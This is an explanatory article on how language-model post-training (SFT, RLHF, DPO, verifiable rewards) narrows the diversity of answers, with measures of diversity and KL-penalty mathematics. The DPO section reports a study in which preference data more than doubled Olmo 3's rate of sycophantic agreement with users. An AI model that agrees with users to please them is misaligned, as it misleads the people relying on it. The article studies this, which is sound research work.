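# Training language models on standard answers: effects on diversity, novelty and open-ended questions

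## What it means to train a model on standard answers

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called the base model. All later training is called post-training, and its purpose is to make the model respond usefully to requests.

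Post-training needs a way to tell good responses from bad ones. Developers very often use a standard answer (or reference answer), which is a fixed response or result that they choose before training and score the model's output against. This works well when there is one right answer. But people also ask language models many open-ended questions, which are requests that many different responses can answer well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort a set of prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. Of these prompts, 45.6% asked the model to write something, 11.2% asked it to brainstorm, and 2.6% asked it to answer a question from a supplied text.

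The question "What is 17 × 24?" has one correct answer, 408. Responses to "Write a metaphor about time" can be better or worse, and many can be good, but none is correct in that sense.

### How a model produces a response

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible response has some probability. Software generates an answer by sampling from this distribution, which is why the same prompt can produce different responses. The model's diversity on a prompt is how much these responses differ from one another, and it depends on how widely the model spreads its probability.

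Users can adjust how the software samples tokens without changing the model, usually by setting the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens more, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, which produces rarer wording and, at high enough values, nonsense.

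Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how temperature affects the variety of metaphors a model writes. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on roughly a thousand example answers, then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. At temperature 1.0, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of responses on average. At 1.2, its share fell to 28%, but every topic kept the same most common image. At each step, temperature changes how much more likely some tokens are than others, but not their ranking.

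### What each stage of post-training rewards

A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. It could likewise treat "What is 17 × 24?" as the first line of a worksheet. To get metaphors from base models, Fortier and colleagues had to begin the sentence for them ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is ..."). The completions from Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm, and many were so loosely structured that the researchers' software could not identify the image.

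**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is the first step in most recipes. The developers collect prompts with a demonstration response for each and train the model to reproduce the demonstrations word by word, so the standard answer is an entire text. Suppose the demonstration for the arithmetic prompt reads "17 × 24 = 408." Training raises the probability of exactly those tokens in that order and lowers the probability of "The answer is 408", which is just as correct. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism with the sentence "I like coffee". When "coffee" is the demonstrated word, training shifts some probability to it from every other word, including "tea", which would also have made a good sentence. The training rule has no natural stopping point, so it keeps lowering the probabilities of the alternatives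 until they approach zero.

This does little harm in arithmetic, because someone who wants the product of two numbers does not care how the answer is worded. It is an odd way to teach the metaphor. Training on a demonstration that begins "Time is a river" lowers the probability of "Time is a thief" as well as that of gibberish, and the rule treats the two differently only according to how probable each already was under the model.

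SFT rewards the exact wording of each demonstration, but what the model says afterwards also depends heavily on what pretraining had already made likely. Fortier and colleagues added a single example comparing time to a sandwich to the training data, then gave the model the same prompt word for word. None of the responses mentioned a sandwich, and 48% compared time to a river, which appeared nowhere among the metaphor examples for that run. The model used the sandwich comparison only when the example was repeated five to seven times in the data.

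**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses raters' preferences among several responses to the same prompt instead of demonstrations. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, which scores any response. The language model then writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern with InstructGPT at OpenAI, using about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. According to Lambert, SFT corrects each token, whereas RLHF judges the response as a whole and trains the model towards a better kind of response rather than a particular one.

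A reward model only approximates what raters like, and training too hard to raise its score can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A weight called β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

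RLHF uses human rankings of responses instead of a standard answer, so nobody specifies the right metaphor about time. But if raters tend to rank a graceful comparison to a river above a startling comparison to a sandwich, the reward model will learn that preference and apply it to every metaphor it scores. On the arithmetic prompt, it would probably score tidy working above a bare "408", and it would penalise 418 only to the extent that training had made it sensitive to the error. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method captures the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

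**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of data as RLHF but no reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that DPO rewrites the RLHF objective so that the model learns directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, which makes it much easier to run. A model can judge the pairs instead of a person. For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). That paper also shows that such data can pass on a tendency unnoticed. The rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled at the DPO stage. The increase was smaller when the researchers trained only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged than when they trained only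 on the other large batch, so the source of the preferences matters.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with a checker, which compares the model's final answer with the reference and gives a reward only if they match. In the mathematics runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model had to put its result in a box, and it received 1 for a match with the reference and 0 for anything else. The standard answer here is only the final result, such as "408" for 24 × 17. A model may split 24 into 20 and 4, do long multiplication, or ramble for a page, and it gets the same reward as long as the last number is right.

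The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and rates each one against the rest of the group, so it doesn't need a separate "critic" model to estimate the expected score (*WildTrace*, 2026). Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times and gets 408 in five of them. Those five score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely and the other three less likely. If all eight answers are 408, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question.

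The metaphor prompt does not fit this scheme. A developer could choose "river" as the reference answer, but then "thief" would earn zero, the same as a blank response. Developers have mostly used RLVR for mathematics, code and similar work; *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it as largely confined to formal settings. Training on those tasks can still affect metaphors, because the same weights produce both kinds of response. Fortier and colleagues print twelve metaphors about time, one from each of four models (two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe) after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, and all twelve compare time to a river.

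Actual recipes vary a good deal in their proportions. Lambert puts Tülu 3 at about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, whereas DeepSeek R1, the model that popularised RLVR, ran it at large scale before returning to SFT and then to a mixture of checked and preference rewards. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialists and then merge their skills into one model. The KL penalty is optional too: the Olmo 3 recipe uses a variant of GRPO without one, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

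### How much freedom each signal leaves

SFT leaves the model the least freedom, because it scores every word against a given text. A verifier checks only the result, so two correct solutions get the same reward however they are written. A reward model rules out no text in advance, and in that sense it leaves the most freedom. But it will rarely give two equally good metaphors exactly the same score, and training pushes the model toward whichever scores higher.

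Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters by training on the same prompts with either a verifier or a reward model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model from Alibaba, and measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another model judges responses to conversational requests. Replacing the verifier with a reward model raised the score from 29.9% to 34.3% when the training prompts were competition mathematics, and from 35.1% to 47.8% when they covered a broader range of subjects. They interpret this to mean that the reward matters mainly when prompts leave room for responses to differ in more than the final answer. That seems right, though the evidence comes from small models and one family of reward models.

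A fixed answer suits the multiplication because all good responses to it agree on 408, so a model that learns to match the reference learns what they have in common. Good metaphors about time share no such answer. Any one of them represents the others poorly, and a response's similarity to it is weak evidence of quality. A question's subject doesn't always determine whether it is open-ended. "Explain 17 × 24 to a nine-year-old" is an open-ended question about arithmetic.

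### Three separate claims

Critics of this kind of training often combine claims that need different evidence. The mildest claim is that post-training makes outputs less varied, so that a model's responses to one prompt resemble one another more than the base model's did. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made metaphors about time the standard example by describing the responses of 25 models as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and 50 responses from each. "River" appeared in 604 of the 750 responses, or 80.5%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute that there are two clusters but accept that responses concentrate on one metaphor. Neither result alone shows that post-training caused this concentration, which would require a comparison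 with base models.

A stronger claim is that **good alternatives are lost**, meaning that the trained model can no longer give some responses the base model could have given, or gives them so rarely that nobody will see them. The same 750 responses show why this shouldn't be inferred from the first claim, since alternatives to the river were scarce but had not vanished. The next most common images were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), followed by a long tail of others. Many of these appeared in responses that offered several metaphors, and among the 617 responses that committed to one, the river's share rose to 85.1%.

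Variety can also fall because bad responses disappear. If a model used to say 398, 408 or 418 and now always says 408, the correct answer, it has become less diverse but has lost only wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in Olmo 3 by measuring how much of the fall in diversity remained when they looked only at correct outputs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% remained, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems. Most of the apparent narrowing on the programming problems therefore came from the removal of mistakes.

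The third claim is that **the model becomes worse at open-ended questions**, which can be false even when the other claims are true. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished model's stories were about 63% less diverse in meaning than the base model's, yet a model used as a judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. Training on mathematics alone doesn't necessarily make a model worse at open-ended questions either. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, it raised the base model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 29.9%, though some of that gain may come from the model learning to answer instead of continuing the page. Training the same base model on chat prompts with a reward model raised the score to 61.2%. Whether the mathematics-trained model counts as worse therefore depends on whether it is compared with its base model or with a model trained another way.

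These tests score each response separately. If a river metaphor is a good answer for the person who asked, it will get full credit, even if the next thousand people who ask also get a river metaphor.

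## How diversity and novelty are measured

Schaeffer and colleagues could measure the variety of metaphors about time by counting images, because a metaphor usually has one image that a reader can name. Stories and advice can't be counted this way, so researchers compute a score from the text itself, often using 10 to 32 responses to the same prompt. Different scores can rank the same two models differently, partly because "diversity" has several meanings. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish three. Variety is the number of different kinds of item in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. For example, a set of fifteen metaphors of time as a river and one of time as a thief has the same variety as a set with eight of each, but worse balance.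 A set with eight rivers and eight streams is perfectly balanced but has little disparity.

### Counting words

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number. For single words (n = 1), "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" score 0.63 as a pair, because they contain eight words in total and five different ones. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" score 1 because all eight words are different, although the two sentences express the same idea.

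Length also affects the score, because words recur more often as a text gets longer. Suppose a program picks words at random from a vocabulary of 100. Ten picks will include about 9.6 different words, for a score of 0.96. Two hundred picks will include about 87, for a score of 0.43, although the program chose just as freely. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, U, by the number that random picking would produce at the same length:

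EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and T is the total number of n-grams. Both random texts now score about 1. The correction works less well on real prose, which doesn't use all words equally often. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 8,000 tokens picked at random would include about 7,700 different ones. Ordinary English of that length includes far fewer because it repeats words like "the". The formula therefore removes only a little of the effect of length.

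Even with a perfect correction, EAD would measure wording rather than ideas. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stories were 63% less diverse in meaning after post-training. The wording of those stories became more varied, with EAD rising from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model.

Length can seriously distort the results when developers train on these scores. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, found that common diversity metrics favour short texts, and so did the reward model they used to judge quality. They tested DivPO, which selects a model's more diverse responses and trains the model to prefer them. In the 3,000 pairs of very short stories it selected, the preferred story was on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected one. A developer who meant to train for diversity could therefore end up mostly training the model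 to write shorter responses.

Divergent semantic integration, which averages the distances in meaning between the words of a story, has the opposite bias and favours longer texts. To correct for length, Deshpande and colleagues ranked each story only against others with the same word count, using 800,000 stories from two models, and reported which tenth of that group it fell into. This fixes the length problem, but most of the metrics they adjusted measure the variety of words within a single story, so a model that told the same richly worded story every time would score well on them.

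### Comparing meanings

To compare ideas rather than words, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The most common score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity (a measure of how similar two embeddings are) across all pairs of responses. Karouzos and colleagues call this score SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT family of embedding models. A score of 0 means that the embedding model detects no difference in meaning between the responses, and a score near 1 means that they have little in common.

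Two sets of responses can have the same average pairwise distance but contain very different numbers of ideas. For example, 16 responses might form two unrelated groups of eight, with identical responses inside each group. Of the 120 pairs, the 64 that join one group to the other have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the average is 64/120, or 0.53. If every two responses instead had a similarity of 0.47, the average distance would also be 0.53, even though the set would arguably contain sixteen ideas rather than two.

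The Vendi score tells these two sets apart. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers summarise a population by its "effective number" of species. For n responses, the calculation starts with an n × n table of the similarities between them, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

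Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all 16 responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is exp(0) = 1. If they form unrelated groups of identical responses, each group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the total. Two groups of eight give eigenvalues of ½ and ½, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. A split of 12 and 4 gives ¾ and ¼, and the score drops to about 1.75 because the second response is rarer.

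| The 16 responses | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Every pair 0.9 similar | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| Unrelated groups of 12 and 4 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Two unrelated groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Every pair 0.47 similar | 0.53 | 7.7 |
| Four unrelated groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Eight unrelated groups of 2 | 0.93 | 8 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |

Going from four groups to eight doubles the Vendi score but raises the average distance only from 0.80 to 0.93. Friedman and Dieng criticize averages in general for this loss of sensitivity as diversity increases.

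The Vendi score is also ambiguous when it is low. Sixteen loose paraphrases of one idea, each 0.9 similar to the others, score 1.76, almost the same as twelve copies of one idea and four of an unrelated one. Karouzos and colleagues report an average of about 1.8 for the finished Olmo 3 models, and that number alone doesn't distinguish the two situations. They also point out that agreement between their Vendi and SBERT scores is not independent confirmation, because they calculate both from the same similarities.

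Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures more systematically. They built sequences of five datasets in which only one of variety, balance or disparity increased, then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Average pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the correct order fell to about half. They advise against using it. For general purposes they recommend Graph Entropy, which they compute from a network linking the embeddings, with Vendi as their second choice.

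That is a problem for research that relies heavily on average distance, but it doesn't make the existing results worthless. Su and colleagues' datasets each contained 10,000 items, whereas a typical experiment on language models compares a handful of much longer responses. Average distance also did better with some other embedding models. The fall from 0.54 to 0.20 in the Olmo 3 stories is large enough that the choice of formula probably doesn't matter much, but a difference of a few hundredths deserves more suspicion.

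### Contradictions and correct answers

Embeddings may place two answers to a political question close together because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary, even if they take opposite sides. Another method, natural language inference (NLI), uses a classifier to estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of responses, researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both directions. The diversity score is 1 minus the average over all pairs. It is near 0 when the responses imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

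On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the finished Olmo 3 reasoning model had an SBERT score of 0.09, but its NLI score stayed above 1. Its answers were similar in content but tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model was expressing several real positions or was inconsistent.

Mistakes raise the NLI score too. "17 × 24 = 398" contradicts "17 × 24 = 408", so a model that keeps giving different wrong answers to the same problem will look diverse. Karouzos and colleagues saw something like this when they stopped the reasoning model from working through grade-school mathematics problems before answering. Its accuracy fell and its NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while its SBERT score hardly moved. Long answers are also a problem, because developers train NLI classifiers on single sentences. Karouzos and colleagues therefore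 compared the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on, so two essays that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated.

For questions with checkable answers, researchers often use **pass@k**, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They may draw n answers for each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n answers include a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, pass@4 for that problem is 0.45.

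Pass@k depends on diversity only indirectly. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts, the first model solves nearly every problem, while the second still solves only half. The ranking of two models can also reverse as k grows. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 reasoning model scored higher than the ordinary chat model at pass@1 (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but lower at pass@16 (95.7% vs. 98.2%).

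A high pass@k can also come from luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time. A model that writes the same correct solution on every attempt gets a perfect score, so pass@k doesn't measure how many different solutions a model can produce. Both limitations matter in the dispute over whether RLVR expands the range of problems a model can solve.

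### One prompt, many prompts, many models

Most of these scores are calculated for a model's responses to one prompt, then averaged over many prompts. For example, Deshpande and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a home city and an occupation. Across 100 responses to this prompt, the model gave 65 different first names but only 33 different cities.

Diversity across prompts is separate from diversity within a prompt. A model could always give the same answer to a given question, and so have no diversity within a prompt, but still have plenty across prompts because each question gets a different answer. If a model instead chose among the same ten openings for every story, its responses to any one prompt would look reasonably varied, even though it repeated itself across prompts. Deshpande and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in stories from two models,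 whose openings often repeated the same grammatical patterns for different prompts.

Diversity across models determines whether a user who is tired of one model's answers can get different ones from another. If every model spread its responses evenly over the same ten ideas, each would score well for diversity on its own, but switching models would give the user nothing new. Schaeffer and colleagues tested for this by pooling responses from 15 models.

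Novelty differs from all three because it depends on what already exists outside the set of responses. A model that recited sixteen well-known proverbs about time would be diverse but not novel, while one that always compared time to a sandwich would be more novel, at least the first time a user saw it, but not diverse. Measuring novelty therefore requires a collection of existing text to compare responses with. McCoy and colleagues took this approach in 2023. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as looking for word combinations that were absent from the training text. Such combinations may be original or just garbled, so this method also requires judging their quality.

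*NoveltyBench* measures the diversity of a model's responses to the same prompt, although its name suggests novelty. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) used it to test 20 leading models on prompts that invite many answers. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), the benchmark takes 10 responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0, and a classifier sorts them into groups of equivalent answers. The "novelty" score is the number of groups, so ten different clichés would get the highest score. Zhang and colleagues found that the best models produced significantly less diversity than human writers, and that larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family.

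A score of ten is not always realistic. One benchmark prompt quoted in *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) asks the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Ten rolls of a fair die show about eight different numbers on average, so a perfectly random model would score about 8. The count also ignores how evenly the answers are spread, so nine "river" answers and one "thief" answer get the same score as five of each.

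### Counting only the good answers

Nonsense can score well on every measure of difference. Text made of random tokens hardly repeats a phrase and has no common theme, so it can beat any sensible set of responses. Shypula and colleagues call random tokens "maximally diverse but utterly useless". Friedman and Dieng say that researchers should use the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. Checking quality is especially important in comparisons with base models, which produce much more broken text. Embedding models may handle such text badly, because developers usually train them on human writing.

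NoveltyBench addresses this with a second score, which estimates how useful the ten responses would be to someone who reads them in order and, after each one, asks for another with some fixed probability. A response that repeats an earlier one scores zero, and any other response gets a quality score from a reward model. If the probability were 0.8, only 64% of readers would reach the third response, so it would count 64% as much as the first. A model that gave ten rivers would get credit for one. The weak point is the reward model, which may give an unusual answer a low score because it is unusual.

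Shypula and colleagues used programming to measure diversity without such a judge. They took 108 competition problems and removed the task from each, leaving only a description of the input, an example, and the name of a function to write. A model could respond with any program that accepted the input. They collected 32 programs for each problem and counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they produced identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code looked different. The researchers call the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32 the **effective semantic diversity**.

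In a comparison of Llama and Tülu models at different stages of post-training, models that had gone through preference tuning (DPO or reinforcement learning) after SFT wrote less varied code than models that had only had SFT. Their code was 0.83 standard deviations less varied in wording and 1.30 less varied in structure. But the preference-tuned models' effective semantic diversity was 0.77 standard deviations higher, because more of their programs worked. Their validity was 0.97 standard deviations higher.

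A model's effective diversity can rise because it writes more valid programs, even if those programs are less varied. Suppose one model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, of which 6 are distinct, and another writes 24, of which 12 are distinct. The second has twice the effective diversity, although half of its valid programs are duplicates, compared with a quarter of the first model's. Shypula and colleagues therefore also looked at valid programs alone, comparing them in pairs because the share of distinct answers falls as the number of answers grows (a model that produces only two distinct answers scores 0.2 on ten samples and 0.02 on a hundred). Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than the SFT models. In their review of earlier work, Karouzos and colleagues report the opposite, crediting the study with finding higher diversity among high-quality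 outputs.

Someone who wants 32 programs and can discard the broken ones is still better off with the preference-tuned model. The case is less clear for creative writing, where no test can determine whether a story works. Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality and similarity of the stories. They then multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of each, instead of applying a cut-off. They report that preference tuning made the wording of stories, though not of code, more varied, and again raised effective diversity well above that of SFT.

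Their raw scores give much weaker support to that last claim. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, prompted without examples, the quality score rose from 59 after SFT to 91 after reinforcement learning, while diversity before adjustment for quality fell from 60 to 25. These changes nearly cancelled out, so effective diversity went from 19.8 to 19.0. For the 70-billion-parameter version, effective diversity fell from 22.8 to 16.0. Across the nine matched comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning in the Tülu 3 family, it rose in four and fell in five. The 8-billion-parameter base model scored only 9.9, so the gain over it is much clearer, but most of that gain had already appeared after SFT.

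## Why maximising a reward narrows the range of answers

In Shypula and colleagues' experiments, preference tuning removed broken programs but left more duplicates among the working ones. Both effects can follow from the mathematics of training. Suppose someone asks a model to name a planet with no moons. Venus and Mercury are both right. Before training, the model answers Venus 30% of the time, Mercury 10%, and Mars, which has two moons, 60%.

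### Copying one demonstration

In SFT, developers supply a demonstration, y*, and training minimises the loss

L = −log π(y*)

where π(y*) is the probability that the model gives the demonstrated response and the logarithm is natural. If the demonstration is "Venus", the loss starts at −log 0.30 = 1.20. It falls to 0.11 when the model says Venus 90% of the time and to 0.01 at 99%, but it reaches its minimum of zero only at 100%. Probabilities add up to 1, so by then Mercury has a probability of zero, just like Mars. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, state the general result: if nothing restricts the distributions a model can represent, the SFT optimum gives the demonstrated response a probability of one on every training prompt.

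The loss does not depend on whether Mercury is a good answer. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The first small training step raises the logit for Venus in proportion to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and lowers those for Mercury and Mars in proportion to their probabilities, 0.10 and 0.60. Mercury's logit falls less than Mars's only because the model was less likely to say Mercury.

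The narrowing comes from giving the model a single text to copy. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a varied set of demonstrations, the loss is lowest when the model's frequencies match those in the data. If the data contained three demonstrations of Venus for every one of Mercury, the loss would be lowest when the model gave Venus 75% of the time and Mercury 25%. Developers also stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, a single demonstration that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect on the responses.

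### Adding a KL penalty to the reward

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_base(y))

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the model that training started with. To find the best distribution, put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The weights π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z, and call the result π*:

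π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, because it depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for Venus or Mercury and 0 for Mars, and β is 0.1. Then exp(1/0.1) is about 22,026. The weights are 0.30 × 22,026 = 6,608 for Venus, 0.10 × 22,026 = 2,203 for Mercury and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 for Mars, which give probabilities of 75.0%, 25.0% and 0.007%. Mercury's probability has risen from 10% to 25%, and the ratio of Venus to Mercury is still 3:1. The model's answers are less diverse only because it has almost stopped giving the wrong answer, Mars.

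The penalty singles out this 3:1 mixture. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without the penalty, every distribution over right answers earns the same average reward. A model that always says Venus and one that always says Mercury both score 1. With any penalty, however small, exactly one distribution is best, and it approaches the starting model restricted to right answers as β approaches zero.

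But when β is small, this mixture scores barely higher on the objective than a collapsed model. At β = 0.1, J is 0.908 for the mixture and 0.880 for a model that always says Venus. At β = 0.001, the difference is 0.0003.

β is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the starting model was right. Dymetman calculates that for the optimal model to be right 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. For the planet question, the figure is 0.38. He suggests that developers choose the share of right answers they want and calculate β from it.

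### Small differences in reward

Z cancels when one compares two responses, a and b, which leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_base(a)/π_base(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) builds most of its analysis on this ratio. The ratio depends exponentially on the difference in reward divided by β, so a small difference can have a very large effect. If Mercury gets a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, the ratio at β = 0.1 rises from 3:1 to 3 × exp(2), or about 22:1.

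| β | Venus / Mercury / Mars, rewards 1, 1, 0 | Venus / Mercury / Mars, rewards 1, 0.8, 0 | Venus to Mercury in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% / 16% / 36% | 50% / 14% / 37% | 3.7:1 |
| 0.1 | 75% / 25% / 0% | 96% / 4% / 0% | 22:1 |
| 0.05 | 75% / 25% / 0% | 99.4% / 0.6% / 0% | 164:1 |
| 0.01 | 75% / 25% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% | over a billion to one |

Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. On that scale, a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose Venus 55% of the time and Mercury 45%. The raters are nearly indifferent, yet the optimum at β = 0.1 almost eliminates Mercury. Dierking and colleagues similarly note that a slight majority in annotation data can turn into a strong preference for the majority's view. Some developers use much smaller values of β. At β = 0.001, which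 GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring response about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before reward training.

This matters more for metaphors than for planets, because a reward model rarely gives two good metaphors exactly the same score. Training likewise amplifies any slight bias in those scores exponentially.

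*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion.

That 2025 paper has a section on how KL penalties "prevent mode collapse". It correctly proves that if the starting model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. But that probability can be tiny. In the last row of the table, Mercury's share is less than one in a billion, so users would almost never see it.

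The same formula gives the reward that would make the two planets equally likely. Mercury's reward would have to be higher than Venus's by β × log 3, which is 0.11 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues base their corrective algorithm, MARA, on this calculation. A weaker penalty can also make a rare answer more likely if its reward is higher. If Mercury's reward were 1.2, it would become more likely than Venus once β fell below 0.18.

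### Equal rewards leave rare answers rare

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio between them stays the same as in the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this is true at every value of β. Lowering β makes Mars less likely, but it doesn't change the ratio of Mercury to Venus. That hardly matters when the ratio is 3:1. But if the starting model had favoured Venus by 999 to 1, the optimum would too, and someone could ask hundreds of times without getting Mercury as an answer.

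This is partly why they call the objective "designed to mode collapse". By their standard, a diverse optimum gives every high-reward response a high probability. A 999:1 optimum clearly fails this standard, but so did the starting model. When right answers earn equal rewards, perfect training leaves any existing imbalance between them unchanged. Such training can explain why a model becomes less diverse by making fewer mistakes, but not why its correct responses become more alike.

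Karouzos and colleagues found that most of Olmo 3's fall in diversity on precise instructions remained when they considered only its correct outputs, so the removal of incorrect outputs cannot explain that part. Olmo 3 also went through SFT and DPO, either of which could have contributed.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly, does change the ratio. With a bonus of weight η, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes proportional to

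π_base(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

If β and η are both 0.05, Venus and Mercury end up at 63% and 37%. With the bonus alone and no KL penalty, they would be equally likely. Unequal rewards still cause exponential differences in probability, and the bonus rewards spreading probability to wrong answers as much as to right ones. This does little harm when Mars is the only possible wrong answer, but a language model can produce an enormous number of bad texts, so a large bonus would be risky.

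### Reversing the KL divergence

A popular explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL divergence used as the penalty. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_base), which averages over the trained model's responses. As Lambert explains, it penalises the model only where the model places probability, so the model can concentrate on one good region and ignore others. The forward KL, KL(π_base ‖ π), averages over the starting model's responses and becomes very large if the trained model stops giving responses that the starting model often gave. Researchers therefore describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering".

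GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks, and then either direction leads to the same result, so the number of peaks depends on the target rather than on the direction of the KL.

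Using forward KL as the penalty also changes the target. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β · π_base(y) / (Λ − r(y))

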